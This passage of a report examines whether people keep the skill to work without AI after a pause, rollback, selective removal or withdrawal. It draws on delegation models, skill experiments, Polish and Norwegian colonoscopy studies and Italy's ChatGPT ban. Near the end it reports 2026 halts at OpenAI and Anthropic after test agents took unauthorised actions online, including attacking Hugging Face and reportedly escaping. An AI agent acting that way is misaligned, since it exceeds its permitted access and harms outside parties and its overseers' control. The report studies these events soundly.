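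The tipping point exists only because people adjust how much they delegate. If a rule fixes the delegated share at p, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), wherever it started. With Δ = 2, that level is 67% of full skill at 20% delegation and 33% at 50% delegation. At zero delegation, anyone who starts with some skill reaches full skill. Selective removal and full withdrawal both fix the share at zero, so this model implies that skill returns once the AI is gone.

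An organisation can also move the boundary without a rollback. Huang and Vishnoi show that making the AI more effort to use, for example by adding a step before staff can consult it, has the same effect on people's choices as a weaker AI. In the clerk's case, enough added effort would make the model at 0.8 as unattractive as the model at 0.5, but she would still have the better model for the cases where she used it.

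A pause is harder to judge from results alone. Huang and Vishnoi show that people who start out less skilled than the AI can do better with it at first but later do worse than if they had never used it. The more capable the AI, the longer the apparent advantage can last. An office that paused new AI and watched only the quality of its work could miss that its staff were losing the ability to work alone.

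The model is a careful thought experiment. Huang and Vishnoi describe their aim as qualitative, and they illustrate how to estimate the model's parameters with invented data on four periods of 50 tasks each. They checked several variations. For example, if people learn something from reading the AI's output, skill under full delegation settles above zero, but the two end states remain. They also say what would count against the model, such as finding that early reliance has no effect on later skill among people who started out equally skilled. The simplest version has one skill, and the extension to several skills treats them all as parts of doing the task rather than checking it.

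### Skills that move separately

Neither model includes a separate oversight skill, which limits what they can predict about rollback and selective removal, since both options leave people with AI output to check. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) treats doing a task and overseeing it as different abilities that don't necessarily rise and fall together. People who delegate may get less practice at the task while becoming better supervisors, so a fall in H doesn't show that oversight has declined by the same amount.

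Heydari also separates lost ability from reduced effort. As an AI becomes more reliable, each check catches fewer errors, and people may check less even though they could still do it well. After a rollback, these people might start checking carefully again once the older model's mistakes gave them a reason to, or once managers rewarded it, but staff who had lost the ability would need practice or retraining. An organisation could tell the two apart by testing people when they are motivated and know they are being tested.

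### How many people each option needs

The models deal with how skilled people are. A simple calculation shows how many people each option requires. A hypothetical office handles 1,000 cases a day. One person can complete 20 cases a day unaided or check 100 AI results. All the AI's results are currently good enough to use after a check.

- **Pause.** The office carries on as before, with 10 people checking 1,000 results.
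- **Rollback.** The older model's results take twice as long to check, so one person can check 50 a day and the office needs 20 checkers. One result in five is unusable, and people have to do those 200 cases themselves, which takes another 10. The total is 30.
- **Selective removal.** The office takes AI out of 100 high-stakes cases. Five people do those cases unaided and nine check the other 900, making 14.
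- **Full withdrawal.** People do all 1,000 cases unaided, which takes 50.

The last column of the table shows what happens if staff can complete only 10 cases a day unaided, half as many as before, but still check as fast as they did.

| Option | People checking AI | People working unaided | Total | Total if unaided speed halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Rollback | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
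| Selective removal | 9 | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Full withdrawal | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

On these numbers, all three partial reversals need fewer people than full withdrawal, but the number needed doesn't consistently rise with the amount of AI removed. The rollback keeps AI on every case, yet it needs more than twice as many people as selective removal and as many as removing AI entirely from half the office's cases.

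That result depends on how bad the older model is. If staff could check its results at the old speed and had to redo fewer than 8% of them, the rollback would need fewer people than selective removal. If they could check only 25 a day and still had to redo a fifth, the rollback would need 50 people, the same as having no AI, and with a worse model the office would be better off without it. A deployer could estimate the checking speed and the share of results to redo in advance by running the older model on a few hundred recent cases and timing the people who check them.

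The pause row doesn't change when unaided speed halves, so the office could lose half its manual capacity without missing a case, and it would notice the loss only when it tried one of the other options.

As with the emergency head scans, selective removal reduces how many people need manual skill, here from 50 to five, but not how much skill each of them needs. The five may need more skill than the average person would after full withdrawal, because they handle the cases where mistakes do the most harm. If those cases are also harder and take twice as long, the office needs 10 people for them instead of five.

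Selective removal doesn't shorten each person's relearning time either. In the first model, going from a skill of 0.4 to 0.8 takes 35 steps whether five people are relearning or 50. But the office can more easily find teachers and cover for five people, and it can choose the five who have kept the most skill. Selective removal is therefore easier in practice, provided the office has five suitable people.

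The office also has to decide whether the same five people do the unaided work every day. If all 14 take turns, each handles about 10% of their cases unaided and delegates the rest. Their skill would then be only about 5% of the maximum under Huang and Vishnoi's formula for a fixed share, with Δ = 2. Five people who did only unaided work would approach full skill. The formula probably exaggerates the difference, because it doesn't count checking as practice. A fixed team would also leave the office short of people for the unaided work if two of the five were ill. Still, the formula gives the office a reason to concentrate practice in a small group, with a few trained substitutes, instead of spreading it over everyone.

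## Experiments on people who lose or receive less automated help

In the models of delegation, people lose skill when they stop practising and regain it when they start again. Researchers have tested parts of this by giving people an AI assistant, taking it away, and comparing them with people who never had one. Others have varied how much of a task the machine does, or how well. Most of these experiments last minutes or hours, so we can learn more from them about how people cope just after losing AI than about how years of use affect skill.

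### Losing the assistant after ten minutes

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems, and one group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems alone.

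The second trial repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension questions. Each pair of figures below lists the group that lost the AI first, then the group that never had it. The last column is the share solved divided by the share attempted.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
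| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could solve three without knowing how to do fractions. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which made the group without AI look stronger than it was. In the repeat, they screened everyone with a short pretest before the AI appeared, and excluded about 12% of each group. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

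Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions, so these gaps are unlikely to reflect the slow loss of skill that the models represent. One explanation is reduced effort. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay was fixed, so people who skipped a problem were choosing not to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels harder after a run of instant answers. Another explanation is missed practice, because the group without AI had just worked through the earlier problems by hand.

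The last column of the table shows that a gap remains among the problems people attempted. That gap may partly reflect differences in effort as well as ability, since someone can type an answer without giving it much thought.

How people used the AI may also matter. In the repeat, 61% of those with AI said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so the hint-seekers may have been more motivated from the start.

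These trials are most relevant to the first hours after selective removal or full withdrawal. Staff who still have the skill might do worse for a while because they are out of the habit of working without AI. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the trials can't show how long that would last. The drop might also be smaller at work, because a radiologist with a patient waiting has a much stronger reason to persist than someone paid $2.60 to solve a set of fraction problems.

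### Skill that people never learned

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes de-skilling (losing a skill), never-skilling (failing to acquire it) and mis-skilling (acquiring a flawed version that looks like real learning). If a hospital takes away its AI tool, a radiologist who used to find small bleeds unaided may need some refresher practice, but a colleague who trained with the tool from the first day may need to learn the task from the beginning.

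The best-known experiment on removing AI is about never-skilling. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. About fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions in which a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and everyone then sat an exam without help. The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period:

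- **Textbook.** Pupils had their notes and the course book.
- **GPT Base.** Pupils also had a plain chat interface to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.
- **GPT Tutor.** The interface was the same, but the model had the correct solution and notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

During practice, pupils with the plain version scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with the hint tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the plain version scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while those who had used the hint tutor did about as well as that group. The exam loss was modest in absolute terms, about 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale where the textbook group averaged 0.32.

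Plain GPT-4 was right only about half the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems. Bastani and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the main problem was pupils using it as a crutch, not its errors misleading them. Plain GPT-4 and the hint tutor differed both in accuracy and in how readily they gave answers, so the exam results alone can't show which difference protected the hint tutor's users.

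The pupils misjudged the effect. Those with the plain version did not think they had learned less, and those with the hint tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. If staff misjudge themselves in the same way, a hospital can't rely on its radiologists' own view of whether they would cope without AI.

The 17% gap is a difference between two groups of pupils after practice, so it doesn't show that anyone lost a skill they once had. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), the source of the first delegation model in the previous section, nevertheless treats the gap as a decline over four sessions and uses it to estimate a rate of forgetting. The paper also describes the hint tutor's users as having "recovered fully", but the experiment did not follow anyone through a loss and a recovery.

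Using AI does not always reduce what people can do without it. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students in Berlin study an economics text for 25 minutes. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some had it only for the last 15 minutes, and some had only the text. All then took a test without the text or the tutor and received a small payment for each correct answer.

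Students with the tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on average than those without it. Those with access throughout scored highest, 0.34 standard deviations above the text-only group, but their lead over students with delayed access was less certain (p = 0.066). The researchers had expected students to do best if they read alone first.

The tasks may explain why the results differ from those in Turkey. The Berlin students were trying to understand a text and could ask the tutor to explain it, while the pupils in Turkey were solving problems and could ask for the solutions. In the hospital, a tool that explains why a shadow on a scan isn't a bleed may leave radiologists better prepared for its removal than one that only gives a score. This choice also matters during a pause, when the hospital adds no new tools but can still change how its existing ones present their results.

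### Learning to find errors in code

Shen and Tamkin (2026) come closer to testing oversight in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library that helps a program run several operations at once. None had used it before. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

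The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster.

InfoQ describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were experienced programmers who were new to this library. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) uses this case to show that a professional can still be a learner in one area, and notes that controlled studies mostly observe students and novices. The experiment shows that experienced people can fail to learn a new skill when AI does the work, which is different from losing an old one.

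The quiz is especially relevant here because it mainly measured what a programmer needs in order to check the AI's work. It covered debugging (finding and diagnosing errors), reading code and understanding concepts, but not writing code. People who had used AI did worse on it, and the largest gap was in debugging. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. They had not planned the comparison by question type in advance, so the debugging result needs to be replicated.

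They also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they worked. The 12 who relied on the AI to write or fix their code averaged below 40% in each subgroup, while the 12 who asked it for explanations or about concepts averaged 65% or more. Two people who let the AI write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%, compared with 39% for four who only pasted in what it wrote.

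Anthropic, the AI developer where Tamkin works, wrote in its own summary that how people used AI "influenced how much information they retained". The experiment doesn't establish this, because the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on practice and elite skill, likewise treats the average effect of having AI as causal but the contrast between styles of use as only descriptive.

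In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after clearer warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that people complied. Online workers on a flat fee may be more tempted to use AI than hospital staff, but an employer that bans it for one task and leaves it available in another window can't assume that people will follow the rule.

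### How much of the task the machine does

Selective removal and some rollbacks reduce automation without eliminating it. Most experiments on working with less automation predate chatbots. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled data from 18 of these experiments to compare degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine takes on later stages of a task, such as making decisions rather than gathering information, or does more within a stage. A hospital tool that puts scans in order has a low degree of automation, while one that writes and sends the report has a high degree.

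With more automation, people performed routine work better and had less of it. But they were less aware of what was going on and recovered less well when the automation failed. If this holds for AI in hospitals, replacing a tool that writes reports with one that only marks suspect regions would make routine work slower but failures easier to handle.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation, no automation, and a partly automated condition in which a computer found and identified a target but the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. People responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Their errors on a tracking task were highest with no automation. Leaving one important decision to the pilot therefore kept some of the benefit of manual work without all of its drawbacks.

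Both sources compare people working at different degrees of automation. They don't follow people who move to a lower degree after years at a high one, so they may underestimate how hard that change is.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to another automation researcher, Kaber, question more broadly whether anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. A hospital ward is such a system. The pooled results are a reason to expect a trade-off there, but the ward would need its own trial to measure its size.

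Results from cars are also mixed. In a newer meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some earlier studies found a less suitable workload with partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more. Giving people part of a task therefore doesn't guarantee they will pay attention to the rest.

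### Checking a weaker model

How well a rollback works depends partly on whether people check the older AI more carefully. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua presents a formal model in which people put in less effort as the AI improves, because they gain less from that effort. As a result, a person and a better AI can together perform worse than a person and a weaker one.

Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. They judged the applicants' mathematical ability, using data from an international test of adult skills (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). He gave some recruiters recommendations from an algorithm and randomly varied the algorithm's quality. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically, according to a summary by Harvard D3, a research institute.

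Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI became "less skilled in their own judgment". This is a stronger claim than saying they paid less attention. Lower effort is the simpler explanation, because reviewing 44 applications gives a professional little time to lose an ability, and Dell'Acqua's own model attributes the result to incentives. If the recruiters were only making less effort, they could start checking carefully again without retraining, as Heydari's argument suggests.

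But the experiment doesn't show that they would, because each recruiter worked with AI of only one quality. Nobody got used to a strong model before receiving a weak one. After a rollback, radiologists might keep trusting the older tool as much as they trusted the newer one. They might also look for errors where the newer tool tended to fail, rather than where the older one does.

None of the experiments described here moved people from a stronger to a weaker AI model after long use. An experimenter could fairly easily have one group work with a strong model for several months and then switch to an older one, while a comparison group used the older one throughout. If the first group caught fewer errors than the comparison group on the day of the switch but just as many within a week, they had probably trusted the older model too much at first. If they still caught fewer after a month of careful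 checking, lost skill would be a more likely explanation. Telling half of the first group about the switch would also show how much a warning helps.

### Which parts of a skill fade first

Pilots are one of the few groups of experienced people researchers have studied after long use of automation. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots and found that their hand-flying held up better than their navigation and fault diagnosis. Bainbridge had warned that both kinds of skill would decline, so these results support her more strongly on diagnosis than on manual skill.

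One explanation is that people retain physical skills better than mental ones. Another is that pilots still practise flying by hand but not navigation. Park and colleagues describe pilots as flying by hand for 5 to 15 minutes per flight, while the aircraft's computers do nearly all of the cognitive work. If the second explanation is right, a few minutes of regular practice preserves both physical and mental skills, and pilots would retain navigation equally well if they did some of it themselves on every flight.

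The two explanations lead to different plans. If mental skills are more fragile, a hospital has to schedule more practice for diagnosis than for manual procedures. If regular use matters instead, a few unaided readings per shift might be enough for both. To tell the explanations apart, an experiment would have to give people equal practice at each kind of skill and test them again after a long gap.

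It is also hard to tell how much skill the pilots had lost. Park and colleagues report that 38% of pilots in related research by Casner and Schooler failed basic tasks that tested awareness of their situation. They treat this as a 38% decline in average ability, assuming that almost every pilot would once have passed. Even if that assumption is right, a failure rate doesn't measure the size of the loss. The pilots who failed could have narrowly missed the standard or completely lost track of their situation, and they would need much less retraining if they had only narrowly missed it.

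For selective removal, the order in which skills fade matters more than the exact figure. A pilot who can hold the aircraft steady may still not know where it is going or what has failed. A radiologist who scrolls through a scan and measures a shadow quickly may have become worse at deciding what the shadow is. A readiness test that covers only the visible, physical part of a job could pass people who can't yet do the rest.

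### Whether oversight skill outlasts manual practice

If people can stop doing a task and still judge how well AI does it, rollback and selective removal become much easier, because the staff who check the remaining AI don't need to practise by hand. To test this directly, researchers would need to have experienced people who no longer do the task themselves check AI output for months, and then count how many errors they catch. None of the experiments above does this.

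The closest evidence is Shen and Tamkin's quiz, which suggests that people who skip the manual work become worse at checking. But its participants were still learning, and the two who questioned the AI about its code scored very well. A larger trial that randomly assigned people to question the AI, paste its code or write their own could show whether active questioning can replace some of the manual practice.

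Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that a short return to manual work made people better at monitoring the machine afterwards. This fits Bainbridge's suggestion of a hands-on period in each shift. It also supports rotating selective removal, in which staff regularly take a function back for a while. The manual work may have helped by renewing people's attention, since a short spell is unlikely to rebuild a lost skill.

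The same uncertainty affects newer work on AI. Tsim and colleagues cite two studies in which people who relied more on AI became less accurate at detecting its errors, but no less confident. These people might have lacked the knowledge to see the errors, or they might have stopped looking. A bonus for each error found would help only if they had stopped looking.

The pilots' results raise the possibility that oversight skill fades before manual skill. Someone who monitors an automated system has to keep track of what is happening and diagnose faults, and the pilots retained these abilities less well than their manual skills. A hospital might therefore be wrong to assume that radiologists who can still read scans can also still supervise a tool.

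These results make it unsafe to assume that people stay competent at oversight without any manual practice. The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning than for experts, and it doesn't show how much practice is enough. The hospital could test the effect of practice on its own radiologists. For six months, all of them would check the tool's results, and a random half would also read one scan in ten without seeing the tool's results. At the end, both groups would look for planted errors in the tool's output and read a set of old scans unaided, with a reward for accuracy in both tests. If the groups differed on only one test, the hospital would know which skill the extra practice protects.

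## Field studies of work after AI became unavailable

Field studies follow people doing their own jobs, sometimes after months of using AI. They are harder to interpret than laboratory trials because other things in the workplace change at the same time.

### Colonoscopy at four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through a patient's large bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. AI detection tools mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

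The fall in endoscopists' unaided detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, mentioned earlier, comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). They studied four Polish centres that introduced a detection tool at the end of 2021 as part of a larger trial. The tool turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same endoscopists worked with AI on some days and without it on others.

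The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, to give people time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. At the earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. They found about as many advanced adenomas, which carry a higher cancer risk, per examination before (0.062) as after (0.063). These are rare, though, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

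The arrangement resembles selective removal because the endoscopists used AI in some cases and had to work without it in others. But the AI was off only on certain days, and the task was the same with or without it.

Endoscopists still did 47% of the examinations in the study unaided after the tool was introduced. That is far more manual practice than the short hands-on period Bainbridge recommended for each shift. If their performance declined anyway, a hospital can't assume that mixing aided and unaided work will preserve the skill it needs.

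### What else changed at the centres

The trial randomised which days had AI, but not which endoscopists had been exposed to it. The drop therefore comes from a before-and-after comparison, without a control group of centres that never received the tool. Other changes that winter could have contributed to it.

One such change was a rise in the number of these examinations, from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues attribute this mainly to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The endoscopists' total workload may have risen much less than this, because they had stopped doing screening examinations. But the patients from the waiting lists may have differed from the earlier ones, and the researchers had no data on how long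 the endoscopists spent inspecting each bowel.

The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and a larger share were men. Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these changes would push the detection rate in opposite directions. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the tool arrived. They could not fully adjust for why patients came, which was unknown for 37% of them.

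The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, more than on the days without AI but less than before the tool arrived. Across all the later examinations, the rate was 24%, compared with 28.4% before. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists had become worse at finding them, even with the tool's help. The difference between the AI-assisted examinations and the earlier ones was not statistically significant after adjustment, so the data aren't enough to settle this.

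The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest. People with high rates may have more skill to lose, but unusually high rates over three months also tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The researchers acknowledge this second explanation, known as regression to the mean.

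In comments published by The Hospitalist, the researchers said the size and spread of the decrease "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in a December 2025 reply to letters about the study, calling their work hypothesis-generating and asking for trials to determine whether the effect is real. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) also treats the result as an early signal because it comes from a single before-and-after study.

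### Lost skill or redirected attention

Even if AI did cause the drop, it may have reduced doctors' effort rather than their ability, to use Heydari's distinction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. Someone with 27 years of experience is also unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like.

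In one of the letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots growths, endoscopists may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what a growth is. This could be sensible while the tool is on, but an endoscopist who keeps the same habits without AI will miss growths, even if their ability to see them has not faded.

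The study doesn't measure how well the endoscopists did these other parts of the job, so it can't show whether they improved. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods of work with the AI off. They also want staff to be able to stay vigilant without AI and use good judgement with it. This matches the earlier expectation that selective removal needs both manual and oversight skills.

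If part of the drop came from different patients or reduced effort, the forgetting rate that Park and colleagues derived from it is too high, and their model would overestimate how much endoscopists need to relearn.

### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists before they had a detection tool, while they used it, and after it was gone. The trial covered 5,013 examinations at three Norwegian clinics between 2021 and 2025. Its main measure was the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

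| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after losing access to the AI than before using it. The inexperienced group found more polyps while using the tool, but the adjusted results show no lasting gain or loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in design could explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegians had stopped using it. The decline may therefore disappear once endoscopists stop using AI altogether.

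This would mean that people perform worse unaided while they still use AI for some cases than after they stop using it entirely. Selective removal might then make it harder for each person to work to their usual standard, which would be another reason to give the unaided work to a fixed group.

There are other possible explanations, however. The experienced Norwegians didn't find more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may have relied on it too little for its removal to affect them. The two trials also used different tools and outcome measures. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI mainly helped endoscopists find adenomas smaller than 10 mm, many of them 5 mm or less, so the Norwegian measure could miss a decline in finding the smallest growths.

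The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a moderate loss either. For the experienced group, the confidence interval extends to odds about 24% lower than before, equivalent to a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, which is close to the Polish drop. In the inexperienced group, three people did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. This group was also still learning over the average of about 17 months between its first and last periods, which could have hidden a loss.

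Pedersen and colleagues cite another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection rates did not fall in the three years after an AI tool was introduced, but they note that general improvement over that time could have masked a loss of skill. Results for trainees are even less certain. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that people who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six endoscopists.

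On balance, the colonoscopy studies give a reason to check how well people perform without AI during selective removal, but little reason to expect that a few months of AI use does lasting damage to experts' skills.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

From the end of March 2023 until late April, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, over privacy concerns. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used the ban to study financial markets in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. They explain that it makes a good natural experiment because the regulator acted for legal reasons, without warning, and after many Italians had started using ChatGPT.

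Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of over 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

That figure should no longer be used on its own, because the researchers replaced the paper with a larger one that doesn't repeat the figure. In the new paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) analysed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before the ban with the first four after it, and used the change in the other three countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban.

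The later study measured whether each person did at least one productive thing on GitHub on a given day, such as submitting code. About 23% of users did so on an average day. The ban changed this share by 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so there was no clear overall effect. Halving output on just two of the four days should have lowered the average by nearly 6 points. The samples and measures differ, but the later result is hard to reconcile with a large general drop.

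Two groups of results did stand out:

- **Less experienced users.** They were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect on their activity shrank after that.
- **Closing issues.** An issue is a reported bug or request. The chance that a user closed at least one on a given day fell from about 1.4% by roughly a third. The drop was larger for experienced users, but less certain statistically.

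The first result may mean that ChatGPT's mistakes were slowing beginners down. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an analysis in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong. They also suggest that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. They count anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as "less experienced", so the group probably includes some skilled programmers who joined the site late.

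The second result fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that people who used AI did worst at debugging, but it could equally reflect the disruption of losing a familiar tool. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, which is little time for an experienced programmer to forget how to fix a bug. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested many outcomes, so they checked their results for false positives. They do not list the fall in closed issues among the results that held up.

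### An incomplete stop

The ban removed only ChatGPT, and programmers could work around it. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in the days after the ban, as did use of Tor, a network that conceals a user's location. Other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, remained available. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound on the effect of losing ChatGPT. They also didn't know who had used ChatGPT before the ban, and including people who never used it would further shrink the estimated effect.

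The ban shows that, in shutdown competence, deciding to stop AI use is much easier than making the stop complete. The authority could block the website for a whole country within days, but it could not make people work without AI. In the Polish centres, by contrast, the tool switched itself off and the endoscopists had no other version to use. An employer that removes AI from a function needs an arrangement closer to the Polish one if it wants its staff to practise unaided.

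Finding ways around a ban also takes time, and Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that this can itself disrupt work. A short dip in output after AI becomes unavailable might therefore come from people looking for a replacement rather than struggling to do the job without AI.

Programmers' habits in 2023 are a poor guide to their habits in 2026. Programmers then typically asked ChatGPT a question and copied the answer into their code. AI agents can now do much longer tasks, and some programmers have never held a job without AI. A ban on all such tools would probably disrupt work far more today, and beginners would be less likely to benefit from it. A ban on a single chatbot might matter less, because there are more good substitutes. The finding most likely to still apply is that people look for ways around a ban.

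Service outages could provide more recent evidence, since they also happen without warning. But they usually last only hours, and a programmer can put off a difficult task until the tool comes back. A researcher would need to follow the work for several days afterwards to tell whether output was lost or only delayed. If people can switch to another provider during an outage, the evidence has the same weakness as that from the Italian ban.

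### Developers who won't work without AI

METR reported in February 2026 that some software developers were unwilling to do tasks without AI. This is evidence of a kind of dependence, but it doesn't show that they had lost the ability to do the tasks.

A developer might refuse to work without AI because they have lost the ability, because the work now seems slow and tedious, or because of the pay. Someone paid by the task earns less per hour if the task takes longer without AI, and someone paid by the hour may think the rate too low for duller work. As with reduced effort, a large enough reward for unaided work would help show whether the developer still has the ability.

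A reversal can fail even when developers still have the skill to work without AI, because they may leave or quietly keep using the tool. A later section describes similar resistance among military users.

Refusals can also make a study underestimate how much people's work would suffer if an employer removed AI from all of it. If people decline the tasks they find hardest without AI, the study measures them only on the ones they can still manage comfortably.

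### How long people take to recover

The Italian study covers four working days, so it can show disruption but not much about fading skill. The Polish study covers about three months of use, long enough for habits to change, but it ended while the endoscopists were still using AI. Neither can show how long people take to recover. The Norwegian trial comes closest because it continued after the AI was gone, but its main results combine all the examinations from the last period, so a decline in the first few weeks followed by a recovery might not show up in the average.

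In a theoretical paper, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of recovery that could take very different amounts of time. People can return to an active, questioning state of mind within minutes or hours if they have less information to absorb and deliberately re-engage. Skills that have faded over weeks or years of disuse need sustained practice. Margondai and colleagues expect relearning to be faster than learning the first time, as memory research has long found, but note that an emergency may not leave time even for that.

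To measure recovery directly, researchers would need about 820 examinations in each period they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the Polish one. The four Polish centres together took about three months to do that many before they introduced AI. A single hospital that removed its tool would therefore be unlikely to see from its monthly figures whether its endoscopists had recovered, and would have to test them on recorded examinations with known correct answers.

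## Pausing: the developers' halts of 2026

Of the four options, a pause should require the least from people who use AI, because the systems they rely on keep running. The developer has to do most of what a pause requires. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training and testing after AI agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. Much of the evidence about these halts comes from the companies, and outsiders have checked only some of it.

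### OpenAI's halts in July and August

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents it was testing were attacking another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, lists what the company then stopped:

- **Tool use in research.** OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each workload separately before letting it resume.
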